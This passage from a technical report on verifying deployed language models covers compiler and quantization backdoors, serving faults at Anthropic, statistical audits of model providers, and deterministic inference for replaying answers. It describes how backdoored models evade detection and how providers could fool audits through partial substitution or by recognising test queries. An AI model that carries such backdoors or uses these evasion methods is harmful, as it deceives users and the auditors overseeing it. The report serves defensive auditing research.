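Wheeler's test can expose a subverted deep-learning compiler even if the verifier doesn't know the trigger. Other people can also recompile a published model with a clean copy of the same compiler and compare the two compiled files. If the compilation is reproducible, ImpNet's extra code would make the files differ. Neither method catches a backdoor in the compiler's public source code. Clifford and colleagues think only a line-by-line reading would find one, and note that people rarely do this for such complex tools.

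A verifier could instead compile the model with two different compilers and compare the answers. With ImpNet, the answers would differ only on triggered inputs, so the host would have to run both programs on every live request, roughly doubling the computation. Clifford and colleagues considered a similar defence for images, in which the model processes each image twice, the second time with faint noise added to destroy the trigger. This would also roughly double the computation, and they expect that an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

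A backdoored model may go undetected even if its outputs from two compilers are constantly compared. Chen and colleagues prepared one image model for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, and its backdoor worked 100% of the time with all three compilers on both CPU and GPU. Any two of the compiled versions would have agreed on the attacker's answer. Backdoors in other models transferred less well, and an attacker can also deliberately target one compiler. A model targeting PyTorch's compiler on a GPU gave the attacker's category 99.8% of the time in that setting and about 10.8% of the time, roughly chance, in the other five. Comparing two compilers would expose that model, but only on a triggered input.

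Comparing the compiled model with the uncompiled one is a better test for crafted models, because the attack requires their outputs to differ, but the tester still needs an input that contains the trigger. Requiring the compiled model to match the original bit for bit would remove the need to find the trigger, because the attacker would have no rounding difference to amplify. This wouldn't stop the quantization attacks, since quantization changes the weights on purpose.

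### Repairing a suspect model

A host can train a model further on clean data to try to remove a hidden backdoor without finding it. A single step of this training cut the GPU attack's success rate to 6% or less. The compiler attack was more persistent, and after further training its trigger still worked 24% and 18% of the time on two models with ten categories and 5% on one with a hundred.

One defence against quantization attacks is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them. The noise moves some weights to neighbouring quantized values, which disturbs the model the attacker prepared. The right amount of noise depends on the model. In *Mind the Gap*, the best noise level for Qwen2.5-3B was ten times the level that was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, and at the higher level Llama's general ability had already begun to decline.

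In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared several newer defences. Some choose their settings by measuring how often the attack succeeds, which a host can't do without knowing what the attack is. QuantGuard, which adjusts how the quantizer rounds, doesn't need that measurement and usually worked well. But under one of Song and colleagues' attacks, Gemma-2-2B still complied with 63% of harmful requests with QuantGuard, compared with 92% without a defence.

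Seo and colleagues' method reduced that figure to zero. It runs each layer's full-precision and quantized weights on the same harmless inputs, finds the main differences between their outputs, and adds a correction to the quantized model. A compact version takes about 3% more memory. The method assumes that the full-precision model is safe, so it would restore any backdoor already active there.

All these repairs complicate verification because the repaired model no longer matches the one evaluators examined. Further training changes the existing weights, and the correction adds new weights. The provider has to declare the repair, and someone has to test the repaired model.

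### Auditing the deployed model

An audit of the original weights applies to a converted model only if the conversion preserves the model's decisions, which neither compilers nor quantizers guarantee. Evaluators should therefore test the version that users will receive and include its hash in the audit.

Testing the quantized model works well against the quantization attacks described here, because quantization is the only trigger and ordinary prompts reveal the behaviour. Anyone who asked the quantized Llama-3.1-8B to write code would have found flaws in about 80% of the results. An attacker could probably train the quantized model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, and evaluators would then have to search for that trigger.

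Evaluators can't test one quantized version and assume that the others behave the same. When *Mind the Gap* attacked nine formats with a single set of weights, the share of answers mentioning McDonald's ranged from 23.9% in one 3-bit format to 85.9% in one 5-bit format. A popular model may have more than twenty quantized versions. A less demanding first check is to give the full-precision model and each version the same prompts and look for large changes in refusals, security flaws or unexpected content, since the attack is only worth carrying out if it causes such a change.

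Compiled models are harder to audit because their backdoors need a trigger in the input as well as compilation. Chen and colleagues ran their four detectors only before compilation. Some detectors are hard to run afterwards. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a trigger by optimising images against the model, which needs functions that compiled programs usually lack. STRIP needs only the model's outputs for altered inputs, so evaluators could try it on the compiled version.

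Evaluators need access to the same server software and type of GPU that the provider will use. PyTorch compiles the model while the program is running, so the compiled model may exist only on the server, and compiling on another type of GPU can produce a different one. If the provider later changes the software or the GPU type, the earlier test results don't cover the new setup, even though every weight file still has the same hash.

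## Serving faults and what outside tests can detect

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving stack made Claude's answers worse. Some users had already complained in April 2024 that the Claude 3 models had become worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied then that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote, in a reply that the programmer Simon Willison reposted.

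### The missing tokens

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. A wrong setting on Google's chips (TPUs) occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in the sampler sometimes made it drop the most likely token.

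Claude uses top-p sampling, so the sampler has to find the most likely tokens at every step. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips, which makes a full sort slow, so it used "approximate top-k", a faster operation whose errors should affect only the least likely tokens. A bug in Google's XLA compiler made this operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

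Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "Nice" 4%. If the sampler wrongly drops "Paris", "Lyon" rises to 60% and "Nice" to 40%, and the answer is wrong every time.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the top token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They traced the problem to mixed precision. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 for speed, so two steps could assign the highest probability to different tokens. On 26 August 2025, the engineers removed the workaround in a rewrite of the sampling code because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the top-k bug.

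Anthropic confirmed the sampling fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September, after about ten days. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September and, as a precaution, for Sonnet 4. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, lists the fault as affecting Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic did not publish what share of requests the sampling fault affected. The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its peak.

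Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The sampling bug also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults together produced contradictory complaints.

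Checking the sampler separately could have exposed the bug. Given the same logits, an exact sort and the approximate one should agree on the top token, and a disagreement would have revealed the fault without anyone judging the quality of an answer. Hashing the weights would not have helped, nor would rebuilding the compiler, since the bug was in the official version. Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k and now runs quality tests continuously on its live systems.

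Some faults appear only when a server is busy. In 2026, users of GLM-5, a Chinese model, reported garbled and repetitive answers that its developers could not reproduce in ordinary tests. When the developers simulated heavy traffic, the faults appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests. At a rate of four per 10,000, an outside tester would need to send about 7,500 requests to a busy server for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

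### Changes around the model

Six months after the sampling fault, users began to complain about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
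| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| New system-prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

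InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights had not changed. The programming interface (API) that other companies use had not changed either, so a customer who tested Claude through it would have found nothing wrong. A manifest listing the system prompt and default settings would have revealed two of the changes immediately, but it would have shown the deletion bug only as a new version of the program.

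In May 2025, after the Grok chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to its system prompt. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, but readers still can't check that the server uses the published text.

### One model from many providers

When a developer releases a model's weights, many companies can sell access to the model, and customers can compare these providers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes a test for this called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends the same prompts to each provider and checks when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right format.

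EvalScope, a testing toolkit with its own version of the verifier, describes the main measure as an F1 score against Moonshot's official results. If the official service calls a tool on A prompts, the provider does so on B prompts, and both do so on C of the same prompts, then

similarity = 2C / (A + B)

In tests of the K2 Thinking model in November 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls and the provider Fireworks made 1,703. Even if Moonshot's service had called a tool on every prompt where Fireworks did, the similarity between the two could not exceed 93%. All calls from both services had the right format.

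A perfect score is not a realistic standard because the tests ran at temperature 1, where the same model makes different choices between runs. Moonshot's table lists its own faster "Turbo" service at 73% or more. A lower score suggests a fault but doesn't identify the cause, which could be heavy quantization or an out-of-date chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2's tool calls, recommends using copies of the model with later versions of the template.

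Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the new test adds image questions to check how providers prepare images, and long maths problems to reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and plans a public leaderboard.

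### Comparing two sets of answers

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the usual situation of a customer who suspects a provider. The customer can choose prompts and settings, read the replies, and compare them with those of a trusted reference copy, but has no access to logits or weights.

For an open model, the customer can run the reference copy. For a closed model, the best available reference is usually the developer's own service, which doesn't help if that service is at fault. The 2025 sampling bug affected Anthropic's service but not Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms, so a customer who used Anthropic's service as the reference might have wrongly blamed Amazon for the difference.

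Because sampling is random, the customer has to compare distributions of answers, which calls for a two-sample test. In Model Equality Testing, the customer collects several answers to each prompt from both services and measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the provider, k measures how similar two texts are, and E is an average. The result is zero if the reference and the provider have the same distribution of answers.

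Suppose the answer to a prompt is either "heads" or "tails", and k is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The reference returns "heads" half the time and the provider returns it 80% of the time. The average of k is 0.5 for two reference answers, 0.68 for two provider answers, and 0.5 for one of each, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain this result, the customer pools the answers, randomly splits them into two new groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the customer concludes that the services differ.

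With an average of ten answers per prompt, this method had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against a range of altered models. Researchers tried it in the summer of 2024 on 31 commercial services running four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The test does not show whether the cause was quantization, a different template or something else.

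A dishonest provider could notice a customer asking the same question ten times and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that avoids this by asking the provider each question only once. The customer generates many answers to the same question with a local copy of the model, uses that copy to score all the answers, including the provider's (for example, by how likely the model was to write each one), and finds where the provider's answer ranks.

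If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many questions, about a tenth of its answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. If too many land near the bottom, the provider's model is producing answers that the genuine model rarely would. The method had more statistical power than earlier tests with the same number of queries, including against quantized, fine-tuned and fully replaced models.

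### Diluted and subtle substitutions

A provider can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does this for a randomly chosen fraction ε of them, MMD² falls to ε² times its value when every request is switched. In the heads-or-tails example, replacing 10% of the answers reduces MMD² from 0.18 to 0.0018, which is hard to distinguish from random variation in a small sample.

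*API-TAIL* (2026) targets this kind of partial substitution. It adjusts for the provider's temperature and then looks for an excess of answers that would be very unlikely from the genuine model. With 200 calls, about 20 of them from the cheaper model, its power against the main substitute was 33% and 69% on two sets of prompts for a Qwen model, and 89% and 100% for a Gemma model. Over 16 combinations of substitute and prompts, the median power was 99%. Detection therefore depends heavily on which model the provider substitutes and what the customer asks.

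Customers also have to allow for legitimate variation. *KBF* (2026), a test of companies that resell access to models, treats a service as matching the reference model if its behaviour stays within the reference's measured variation, including reasonable differences in wrappers, temperature and server software. This allowance keeps the test from flagging honest resellers, but a substitute that differs from the real model by less than this will also pass.

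A quantized copy of the declared model is especially hard to detect. *CertClaim* (2026) checks claims about the models behind coding agents, partly with short questions outside the normal coding sessions. A provider can easily recognise these questions because they have a single turn and no tools. When a simulated provider answered half of them with the genuine model, Qwen3.5-27B, *CertClaim* detected a 4-bit copy in only 15% of audits and a version altered to preserve the model's behaviour in 10%. It still detected a smaller Qwen model every time, because that model also behaved differently during the coding sessions.

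An audit is harder to recognise when it uses real work as the test. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) records what a coding agent does on the customer's computer, including the commands it runs and the files it changes, and compares this with earlier records from the declared model. A lasting change suggests the provider has switched models, though the method is not meant to prove which weights produced the work.

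### The choice of prompts

*One Token Is Enough* uses new versions of everyday questions for each audit, so a provider can't prepare answers in advance. It argues that a provider able to match the declared model on arbitrary prompts is in effect running that model, but no audit can test every prompt.

*Trust from afar* tested detection on GPT-2, a small and old language model. Its main finding was that detection depended more on the choice of prompts than on how the model had been changed. One server detected prompts made of repeated tokens and passed those tests by answering with the genuine model, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of prompt exposed it. A model with a backdoor passed with every ordinary kind of prompt, but one query designed around its trigger revealed it.

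An outside verifier rarely knows the trigger. In Fogel and colleagues' edited template, it was the phrase "please answer precisely". If a customer never types that phrase, the deployed model's answers come from the same distribution as the reference answers. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will then raise an alarm 5% of the time, however many prompts the customer sends.

Guessing the phrase is impractical. There are 125 trillion ways to choose three words in order from a list of 50,000, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. Broad faults are much easier to find because they affect many prompts, so a customer doesn't need to know in advance what went wrong.

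A provider can also single out users by account, location or payment details. Suppose it gives altered answers to ten of its 1,000 customers. A verifier with one randomly chosen account has a 1% chance of being among them. If 50 randomly chosen customers ran the test and compared results, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was a target. Even then, that customer would have to send a prompt that reveals the difference.

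Uneven treatment also happens by accident. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 affected about 30% of Claude Code users at least once. Because the routing was "sticky", a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it. Repeating a test from one account therefore gave little information about other users. On Google's cloud platform, the same error affected fewer than four requests in a million.

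*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out that a provider switches models during an audit. Ruling this out requires the provider's cooperation. The provider could disclose the random seed behind each answer so that a verifier can replay the request, or supply a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation that ties the answer to particular weights.

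## Making inference independent of server load

A verifier who knows a request's random seed can replay it, but comparing the answers reveals little if an honest server's answer varies between runs. In the Feynman experiment by Thinking Machines, 1,000 runs with greedy decoding produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Two of those runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time, although nobody had tampered with anything.

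The experiment, from September 2025, used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 with its reasoning mode off and the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". When the company repeated the runs with kernels it had rewritten to be batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers were identical. With batch-invariant kernels, a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

### Why load changes an answer

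In some GPU kernels, cores add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which is unpredictable. A language model typically needs none of these kernels to generate text, so the common explanation that they make its answers vary is typically wrong. Thinking Machines got identical bits from 1,000 repeats of one matrix multiplication because the multiplication did not use such a kernel.

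The result changes when the size of the batch changes. In another test, the company multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone. Repeating either calculation gives the same bits, but the two versions of the first row differed by as much as 1,669. (The test used large numbers, and each result was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million.)

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum a + b + c + d on a GPU with two cores to explain why inference depends on server load. If a request arrives alone, the kernel splits its sum so that both cores have work, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each core can take whole requests, so the kernel calculates ((a + b) + c) + d.

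Suppose a is 1.00, the other three numbers are 0.004, and the computer keeps three significant digits:

(1.00 + 0.004) + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01

((1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

The small numbers change the total only if two of them combine first.

Both calculations are deterministic, so a server that received exactly the same batch of requests would produce the same output. But each user controls only their own request, and the rest of the batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment.

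### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel groups the numbers it adds in the same way at every batch size. Thinking Machines had to change three operations, all of which add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the average of their squares. An ordinary kernel assigns each token to one core when the batch has enough tokens, but may split each token's sum of squares across several cores when there are only a few. The batch-invariant version never splits the sum, so some cores are idle when the batch is small.

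In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A small batch has too few tiles for all the cores, so ordinary kernels often split the sums too (split-K). They may also switch to a different hardware instruction for small tiles, which can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines compiled one kernel configuration for every batch size. It was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

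Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and servers process long texts in pieces. To avoid repeating work, a server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. Suppose the cache holds 80 tokens, 48 new ones arrive, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 arrived at once, they would fill four blocks, and the sums would round differently. Thinking Machines therefore adds the new tokens to the cache before calculating attention, so the layout is always the same.

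Long texts also require splitting each attention sum across several cores. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces to keep the GPU busy, and might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Even with these kernels, the scheduler can let one user's prompt affect another's result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this in SGLang, another open-source serving program. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive, the server reads 8,192 tokens at a time, and the attention kernel uses pieces of 2,048. The usual scheduler would take the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second piece after 144 tokens. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut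 would fall somewhere else. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048.

### The cost

To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Later that month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang with its two best attention programs, and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

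Measurements from 2026 show that the slowdown can be much larger. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once on SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode. When one request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. In tests of vLLM 0.25.0 by Zhao and colleagues, batch invariance raised the time to generate one token for each of 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, and in longer tests it cut the server's total output by up to 74%.

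Better kernels can avoid most of this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One gives each text to a single core, which works well when the GPU is full. The other spreads a text over several cores and handles the work left at the end. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible. It also replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library, which matches or beats ordinary split-K in most of the cases that matter to it. Few hosts could do the same, because it takes specialist work for each model design and type of GPU.

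Two methods with less overhead keep most of the ordinary kernels. Zhao and colleagues rely on most kernels treating every position in a batch alike, so a request's result stays the same as long as the batch size does. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a size of 256 with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, padding wastes a lot of computation when the server has few requests. With one active request, the system was slower than the batch-invariant mode at fixed batch sizes above 64.

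Gond and colleagues generate tokens with the fast kernels and recalculate them in groups of fixed size before releasing them to the user. If a token differs, the server resumes from the last one that matched. More than half of the requests never needed a correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. This option could weaken an audit, because if users have to ask for determinism in advance, a dishonest provider knows which requests somebody might replay and can use the audited weights only for those.

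### How well the current modes work

vLLM and SGLang leave determinism off unless the host turns it on. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models that developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the attention programs that its deterministic mode supports, and not all of them can reuse cached text.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked both modes on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. They compared the full set of logits bit for bit after changing one of four things: the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, whether the model generated an answer or read the same answer as part of a prompt, and whether the server reused cached text. The table shows how many comparisons matched. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention kernel.

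| Model and deterministic mode | Batch (of 296) | Divided prompt (of 90) | Generated or read (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM, FA3 or Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B, vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B, vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
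| Gemma-3-4B, SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

The modes worked well for Llama but failed every kind of test for Gemma. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether to enforce that window, and this decision also affects how it divides the sums. One user's long text can therefore still change another user's logits.

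The third test matters most for replaying answers. A verifier already has the provider's answer, so the quickest check is to feed the model the prompt and answer together and compare the logits at each position. According to Gond and colleagues, reading text this way is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as generating it. With SGLang's Triton kernels, an honest provider would fail this check almost every time, even with Llama, because those kernels use different methods for reading and generating.

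Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to show that these changes cannot affect its logits. Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU behave as described. It covers only consistency, so, as the researchers note, a server that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

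### Different GPUs and different numbers of GPUs

Load is only one source of variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights in 12 setups, varying the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). All the runs used greedy decoding.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the 12 setups in BF16. The length of a typical answer varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, accuracy varied by 1.7 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only one point, although the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between setups.

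In FP32, only 2.2% of those answers differed, and the variation on AIME disappeared. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. The researchers' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

This is good enough for most benchmarks, but a verifier would still find occasional mismatches and couldn't tell whether they were innocent. The provider would also have to serve its real users at the higher precision, since a replay has to use the same number format as the original run.

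Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition even with batch-invariant kernels. In the earlier example, a single GPU might calculate ((a + b) + c) + d. If the host divides the model between two GPUs, each adds two of the numbers and the server combines the results, giving (a + b) + (c + d). *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that moving between one, two, four and eight GPUs changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME by more than 4%. The paper's kernels add in pairs, following the same tree within each GPU and between GPUs, so the results are identical for all four GPU counts. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes kernels that do this for other ways of dividing a model too.

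RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, fixes the order across different types of GPU. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how it multiplies matrices. Each entry of the result is a sum of products,

C(i, j) = A(i, 1)·B(1, j) + A(i, 2)·B(2, j) + … + A(i, K)·B(K, j)

The GPU can calculate different entries in any order or at the same time, but it must add the products within each entry from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, so that their results don't vary with the hardware.

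RepOps took 58% longer than ordinary PyTorch to run a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100 GPU, and 218% longer on the older T4. An 8-billion-weight Llama took 98% longer on a larger A100. Both RepOps and PyTorch ran in FP32, the only format RepOps supported. FP32 is about half as fast as BF16, so a host that normally serves the 8-billion-weight model in BF16 might need roughly four times as long with RepOps. RepOps also ran on only one GPU at a time, and Qwen3-235B would take up about 940 gigabytes in FP32, far too much for a single GPU.

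Arun and colleagues built the library to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to two providers, and if their results differ, the providers exchange hashes of their intermediate results to find the first operation on which they disagree. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes far less computing power than running the whole model. The method works if at least one provider is honest, but honest providers must get identical bits whatever GPUs they use.

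### Equality checks on a fixed stack

Batch invariance lets a verifier require an identical answer without knowing how busy the server was. The verifier still has to use the same type and number of GPUs, the same kernels and library versions, and the same number format, so the provider must include all of these in its declared inputs. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or PyTorch version can change the result of a calculation that gives identical results every time on one machine.

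The check also works at temperatures above zero. SGLang's deterministic mode calculates the random numbers for each request from a seed, which is 42 unless the user chooses another. The same seed and logits always give the same token, so a verifier can replay a randomly sampled answer.

Before treating a mismatch as suspicious, the verifier should run the declared model repeatedly on the declared stack, varying the load and the way the server divides the text, and check whether the outputs match. Gemma would have failed that test in both vLLM and SGLang. For providers that can't accept the slowdown from batch invariance, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes keeping the ordinary kernels and recording the batch size for each step so that the verifier can recreate it.

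## Replaying inference bit for bit on other hardware

*IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing model providers, says that exactly reproducing a language model's run is infeasible. Four months later, Cankaya, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to Cankaya, ordinary inference programs are already deterministic for a verifier who knows the GPU model, the exact deployed weights, how the host divides the model between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU, because a program on an ordinary processor can copy the GPU's rounding.

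### Tests on unmodified servers

Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud companies and ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, another common program for running models, with no determinism settings on. The prompts were typically about 10,000 tokens long. The tests compared log-probabilities and, where the software exposed them, numbers from inside the model. For generation, every run received the same tokens so that an early difference could not cause two runs to continue with different texts.

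Repeated runs gave identical bits for nearly every model when all the listed conditions stayed the same. The models included versions of Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, in formats from 4 to 16 bits.

In one test, Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ten times on each of seven GPU products. The ten results from each product were identical. Results also matched between the two versions of the A100, and among the two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, which has the same type of tensor cores. The A100, A40, H100 and L40S all gave different results from one another. A verifier therefore needs to know the GPU model but not which individual chip ran the request.

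The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, but the number of requests often did. That effect disappeared when the server processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, probably because the software then used the same kernels at every batch size.

In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found an exception to Cankaya's claim on the H100. When they ran Qwen3-8B on one request at a time with greedy decoding, repeated runs gave different answers. The cause was the default attention kernel from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. At the 280th token, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. With that kernel turned off, all the runs were identical.

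### Atomic additions

Cankaya found only one source of true randomness, a GPU instruction called atomic addition. It lets several cores add their results to one shared total. Each addition finishes before the next begins, so none is lost, but the cores take turns in order of arrival.

That order affects how the total rounds. The order can change from run to run because it depends on things like memory delays and the chip's temperature, and a verifier couldn't recreate it from the facts on Cankaya's list.

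Modern inference programs rarely use atomic additions on floating-point numbers, but Cankaya found them in some kernels for dequantization, the step that turns a quantized model's integer codes back into weights during the calculation. Qwen3-8B quantized with GPTQ gave identical results between runs with vLLM's Marlin kernel. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM switched to the ExLlama kernel, which uses atomic additions, and the log-probabilities changed between runs. Cankaya also saw varying results from Kimi-K2-Thinking and traced them to the dequantization of its 4-bit weights. A host can often avoid the problem by choosing another kernel.

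### What the provider has to record

For inference without atomic additions, Cankaya lists five facts that a verifier needs:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that the server uses
- how the host divides the model between GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating answers
- the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size normally changes while the server runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the server processes prompts for some requests and generates answers for others in the same step, it also has to record each request's stage and length. These facts determine the logits. To reproduce the sampled tokens as well, the verifier needs the temperature, the random seed and the other sampling settings.

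Only some software updates change a model's internal numbers. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, changed nothing on the A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the numbers by 1% to 5%.

A version number may also fail to identify the kernel, because some software times several kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that repeating one such search on the same GPU changed the chosen kernel for one of nine matrix shapes, because two candidates were almost equally fast. The provider should therefore record which kernel the software chose.

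The current date is an input that is easy to overlook. The chat template for Llama 3.2 writes it into the system prompt. When a set of tests in the same study ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs for this reason alone. A verifier who replays a request a week later has to set the date back to the day of the original request.

With a complete record, the simplest way to replay a request is to use the same type of GPU. Using another type adds rounding differences that can hide a false record. Cankaya measured this by replaying runs on a different type of GPU with one setting wrong, then dividing the resulting difference by the difference changing the GPU causes by itself. A ratio near 1 means the verifier can't detect the wrong setting.

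| Wrong setting | Ratio when reading | Ratio when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization method | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention program | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

A provider could therefore misreport its batch size undetected if the verifier had only the wrong type of GPU. To check the batch size, the verifier has to eliminate the hardware difference.

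### Copying a GPU's rounding on a CPU

Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that runs a model on an ordinary processor and copies every rounding step of a chosen NVIDIA GPU.

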